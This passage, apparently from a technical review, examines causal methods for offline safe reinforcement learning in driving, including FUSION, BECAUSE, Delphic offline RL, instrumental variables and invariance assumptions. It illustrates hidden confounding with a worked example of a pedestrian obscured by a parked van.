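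The cost combines crashes with speeding. A collision adds 1, as does leaving the road, and either one ends the drive. Speeding adds 0.02 per step for every km/h above 40. FUSION failed in 18 per cent of the drives in denser traffic. Even if the car both hit something and left the road in all of those, crashes would add only 0.36 to the average cost, so at least 0.54 of FUSION's 0.90 came from speeding. By the same reasoning, at least 5.0 of BCQ-Lagrangian's 6.22 came from speeding. The gap in cost between the two is therefore mostly due to speeding, and the success rates are a better guide to crashes.

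A single drive with a cost below 1 contained no collision or departure from the road, as Lin and colleagues say, but an average cost below 1 doesn't rule these out. With an average of 0.90, up to 18 per cent of drives could have included a crash, though some drives may have failed because the car ran out of time.

### Is the structure causal?

Lin and colleagues also examined FUSION's attention weights, averaged over 30 drives. The first layer attended almost only to the previous step, and attention overall was sparser than in the version without the world model. They interpret this as a sign that FUSION had captured the structure of the environment.

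But attention weights show which inputs a network uses to predict the logs, and an input can be useful for prediction without being a cause. In the pedestrian example, braking predicts collisions well. A network could put all its attention on braking, which is as sparse as attention can be, and still learn that braking is dangerous. The order of events helps a little, since a later event can't cause an earlier one, but it doesn't rule out a hidden cause of both. FUSION's definition of a structural causal model excludes hidden causes by assuming that the noise in different variables is independent.

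Bisimulation has the same limitation because it compares the costs and next states recorded in the logs. It also needs accurate predictions of what follows each action, which Lin and colleagues say generally requires varied data with good coverage. They list the use of a single, fairly simple simulator as another limitation.

The ablations are better evidence for FUSION than the attention weights are. In denser traffic, the full method kept 91 per cent of its original success rate, while the version without bisimulation kept 14 per cent. So besides improving driving in general, bisimulation made the policy much less sensitive to the change in traffic, as intended, which is useful whether or not we call the representation causal.

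The tests don't show whether the causal form of the training tasks matters. Predicting future states gives any network more to learn from, so a plain prediction task might have helped as much as one split into separate factors. The comparison also omits the Constrained Decision Transformer, the method most like FUSION. Testing that method and a version of FUSION that predicts the whole next state at once would show how much of the benefit comes from the transformer and how much from the causal structure.

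### Learning what to ignore

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) separates relevant from irrelevant variables by comparing several environments. It assumes that each observation mixes a part $s$, which determines the expert's action and behaves the same way in every environment, with a part $\eta$, which doesn't determine the action and can behave differently in each environment. For example, driving logs from several cities might share the same rules for following another car but have different buildings in the background. The method learns a separate encoding of each part, trains the two encodings to share as little information as possible, and lets the policy use only the encoding of $s$.

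This requires logs from environments that differ in their irrelevant features. If every drive were recorded in one city, the logs would contain no evidence that its buildings don't matter. Bica and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden confounders and that $s$ responds to actions in the same way after the change. In Lin and colleagues' tests in denser traffic, the method had a cost of 7.29 and a success rate of 0.32. These results don't fairly test the invariance idea, because the method imitates its demonstrators without a reward or cost signal, and many of the demonstrators here drove aggressively.

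Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *BECAUSE*, look for causal structure more explicitly than FUSION does. Their method learns a model of the environment in the form

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top} M\, \mu(s'),$$

where $\phi$ and $\mu$ turn the present and the next state into lists of features. Each entry of the matrix $M$ links one present feature to one future feature. Statistical independence tests set many of the entries to zero, and the planner then avoids actions whose outcomes the model finds uncertain. The method assumes that the pattern of links stays the same when the environment changes.

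BECAUSE also aims to correct for confounding through the behaviour policy, by averaging over the hidden variable $u$:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_u\left[T(s' \mid s,a,u)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_u\left[\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)\right]}.$$

This correction fails in the pedestrian example. The formula gives a collision risk after braking of $0.009/0.18 = 5$ per cent, the same misleading figure as the logs. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) uses the same expression to describe what confounded logs contain. The expression equals the true effect of an action if the hidden causes of the drivers' choices are independent of the hidden causes of the outcomes, but then there is no confounding to correct.

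The experiments covered 18 tasks, half of them in changed environments. BECAUSE succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time in familiar environments and 43.0 per cent in changed ones. A version that left every link in place succeeded 57.9 and 33.2 per cent of the time. Sparse structure therefore helped in both settings, but BECAUSE kept 59 per cent of its success rate after the change, almost the same share as the other version's 57 per cent. Unlike bisimulation in FUSION, sparse structure seems to have improved the model in general without adding much protection against the change.

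These scores also don't measure safety. The tasks have no cost limit, and in the driving tasks the goal is to cause a crash between a pedestrian and a self-driving car, to produce dangerous test scenarios.

Drivers' habits can create spurious correlations too. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes *policy confounding*, in which a program's own behaviour makes an otherwise irrelevant observation informative. For example, if everyone slows down before a certain bend, a network can infer the car's speed from its position and ignore the speedometer. That inference fails once the car approaches the bend at a different speed. Suau shows that training with advantages reduces policy confounding in programs that learn by interaction. FISOR's weights also use advantages, but this doesn't establish that they reduce it when learning from fixed logs.

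Finding the irrelevant variables is the hard part. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their algorithm, CausalPPO, removed at least 99.8 per cent of the performance gap caused by spurious features. But CausalPPO is built to ignore those features, so the result shows that knowing what to ignore helps, not that a program can discover it from data.

### When the cause is missing from the logs

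If the company can find out afterwards where the pedestrians were, perhaps from street cameras, it can correct the estimate directly by calculating the collision risk of braking when a pedestrian is present and when none is, then weighting the two results by how often each case occurs. Otherwise it needs another source of information.

One option is an *instrumental variable*, which affects the action but influences the outcome only through that action. Shao uses the example of airline tickets, where fuel costs change the price but not the demand. For the parked van, suppose the company had fitted half its cars, chosen at random, with a chime that reminds drivers to brake. The chime raises the braking rate by 10 percentage points, from 90 to 100 per cent when there is a pedestrian and from 10 to 20 per cent when there isn't. The collision rate falls from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent. Dividing the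 change in collisions by the change in braking gives

$$\frac{-0.4}{10} = -0.04,$$

so braking lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, which is exactly the difference between 5 and 1 per cent. The company gets the right answer without ever recording a pedestrian. But it works only if the chime has no other effect on collisions, and this simple version also requires the chime to increase braking equally with and without a pedestrian. Logs collected for another purpose may not contain anything like it.

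*Proxy variables* are recorded quantities, such as the time of day near a school, that carry information about a hidden variable. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to correct reward estimates. It shows that the usual ways of learning a model of the environment are inconsistent when a hidden context influenced the recorded actions, so even unlimited data would not lead to the right answer. This is a concern for PROCO and GORMPO, which generate extra training steps from such models.

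Delphic offline reinforcement learning is for cases where no such information exists. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, train several models that all fit the logs but make different assumptions about the hidden variable. More data can't reduce the resulting uncertainty about each action's value. The method measures this uncertainty as the variance of the value estimates across models, and subtracts a multiple of it from the action's estimated value.

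In the pedestrian example, one model might include the hidden pedestrian, and another might attribute the collisions to cars being hit from behind when they brake. The first gives a risk of 1 per cent for braking and 5 per cent for not braking. The second gives 5 per cent for braking and 0.6 per cent for not braking. The average risk is slightly lower for not braking, at 2.8 per cent against 3.0 per cent. But the two estimates differ more for not braking, with a variance of 4.8 against 4.0 in squared percentage points. If the program adds at least 0.24 times the variance to each average risk, it correctly chooses to brake.

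That result depends on which models the program considers. From the logs alone, the risk of always braking could be anywhere from 0.9 to 82.9 per cent, because drivers didn't brake in 82 per cent of passes and the logs don't record what would have happened if they had. For never braking, the range is 0.5 to 18.5 per cent. A program that planned for the worst case compatible with the logs would therefore never brake. Pace and colleagues train only a subset of the compatible models, which avoids such extremes, but the outcome then depends partly on which subset they train.

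The main test used the records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays and left out up to 14 variables that doctors had used to choose treatments. With all 14 removed, the method scored 62.2, against 59.3 for the offline method it builds on. With none removed, they scored 67.6 and 68.2 respectively. The method reduced the harm from hidden confounding but did not eliminate it. The scores are estimates from the records of how well a treatment policy would do, so they don't measure how often it would violate a safety constraint.

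Jing and Nakahira connect causal estimation to safety more directly, and to their knowledge they were the first to use it to quantify long-term risk in a safety certificate. Their method filters a policy's proposed actions, aiming to keep the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode at or above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance the designers choose. To estimate that probability, they give an episode a reward of 1 if it ends without a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward then equals the probability of staying safe, so existing causal methods for estimating rewards can also estimate this probability.

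Jing and Nakahira prove that, given suitable starting conditions, their filter can always find an action that keeps the risk within the tolerance. However, they assume that the hidden variable depends only on the present visible state and not on its own past. A pedestrian hidden behind a van violates this assumption, because someone who is there now will very probably still be there a tenth of a second later. The method also needs a causal estimator, which requires suitable extra information such as an instrument or a proxy. They tested the method only in numerical simulations.

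### Changes that invariance can and cannot handle

Causal methods assume that some mechanisms stay the same when the environment changes, so it matters which ones do. The table gives the collision risks for several changes to the pedestrian example.

| Change | Always braking | Never braking | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scenery | 1% | 5% | That scenery doesn't matter, from logs with varied scenery |
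| Pedestrians in 30% of passes | 3% | 15% | How common pedestrians are in the new place |
| Wet road, where 40% of passes with a pedestrian end in a collision even if the car brakes | 4% | 5% | How well cars brake on wet roads |

In the last row, the probability of a collision after braking for a pedestrian rises from 10 to 40 per cent. An invariant representation handles the change of scenery well because it can leave the scenery out. It can also handle more pedestrians if the sensors detect them, because the right action in each state is the same and only the frequency of the states has changed. If the sensors don't detect them, the company has to recalculate the average risk.

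A wet road changes the mechanism that links braking to stopping, so we cannot learn how often braking fails in the wet from dry-road logs, however the logs are encoded.

Liao and colleagues offer a way to combine data when some mechanisms change and others don't. They draw a causal graph and mark the variables whose mechanisms might differ between the place each dataset came from and the place where the policy will run. Mathematical rules then determine whether the datasets together contain enough information to work out an action's effect in the new place. For a wet city with many pedestrians, the company might take the share of pedestrians from a street survey and the failure rate of braking from a test track. With the figures in the table, the risk of always braking would be $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12$ per cent, even though no dataset included a drive through that city.

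The approach also covers hidden confounders if the data include suitable instruments or proxies. For one-step decisions with linear models, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. But someone has to supply the causal graph and know which mechanisms might change. The experiments are numerical, and the guarantees concern reward. A company could penalise collisions in the reward, but that would not limit how often they occur.

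The tests of FUSION and BECAUSE mostly involved the milder changes. Denser traffic makes a car meet others more often but probably doesn't change how its brakes work. FUSION's results are therefore good evidence that a policy can cope with busier roads in one simulator, but little evidence that it can cope with slippery ones. The BECAUSE tests changed the number of doors to open, the number of pedestrians, or a chance link between an object's colour and its position.

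An invariant representation could even make the slippery road more dangerous. Bica and colleagues mention changing weather as a case where the surroundings vary while the dynamics of driving stay the same. Suppose all the rainy drives in the logs took place in light drizzle, on roads with good grip. Rain would then have had no effect on braking, and a method that drops irrelevant variables would correctly drop it. In a downpour, the car's cameras would still record the rain, but the policy could not respond to it because the representation would leave it out.
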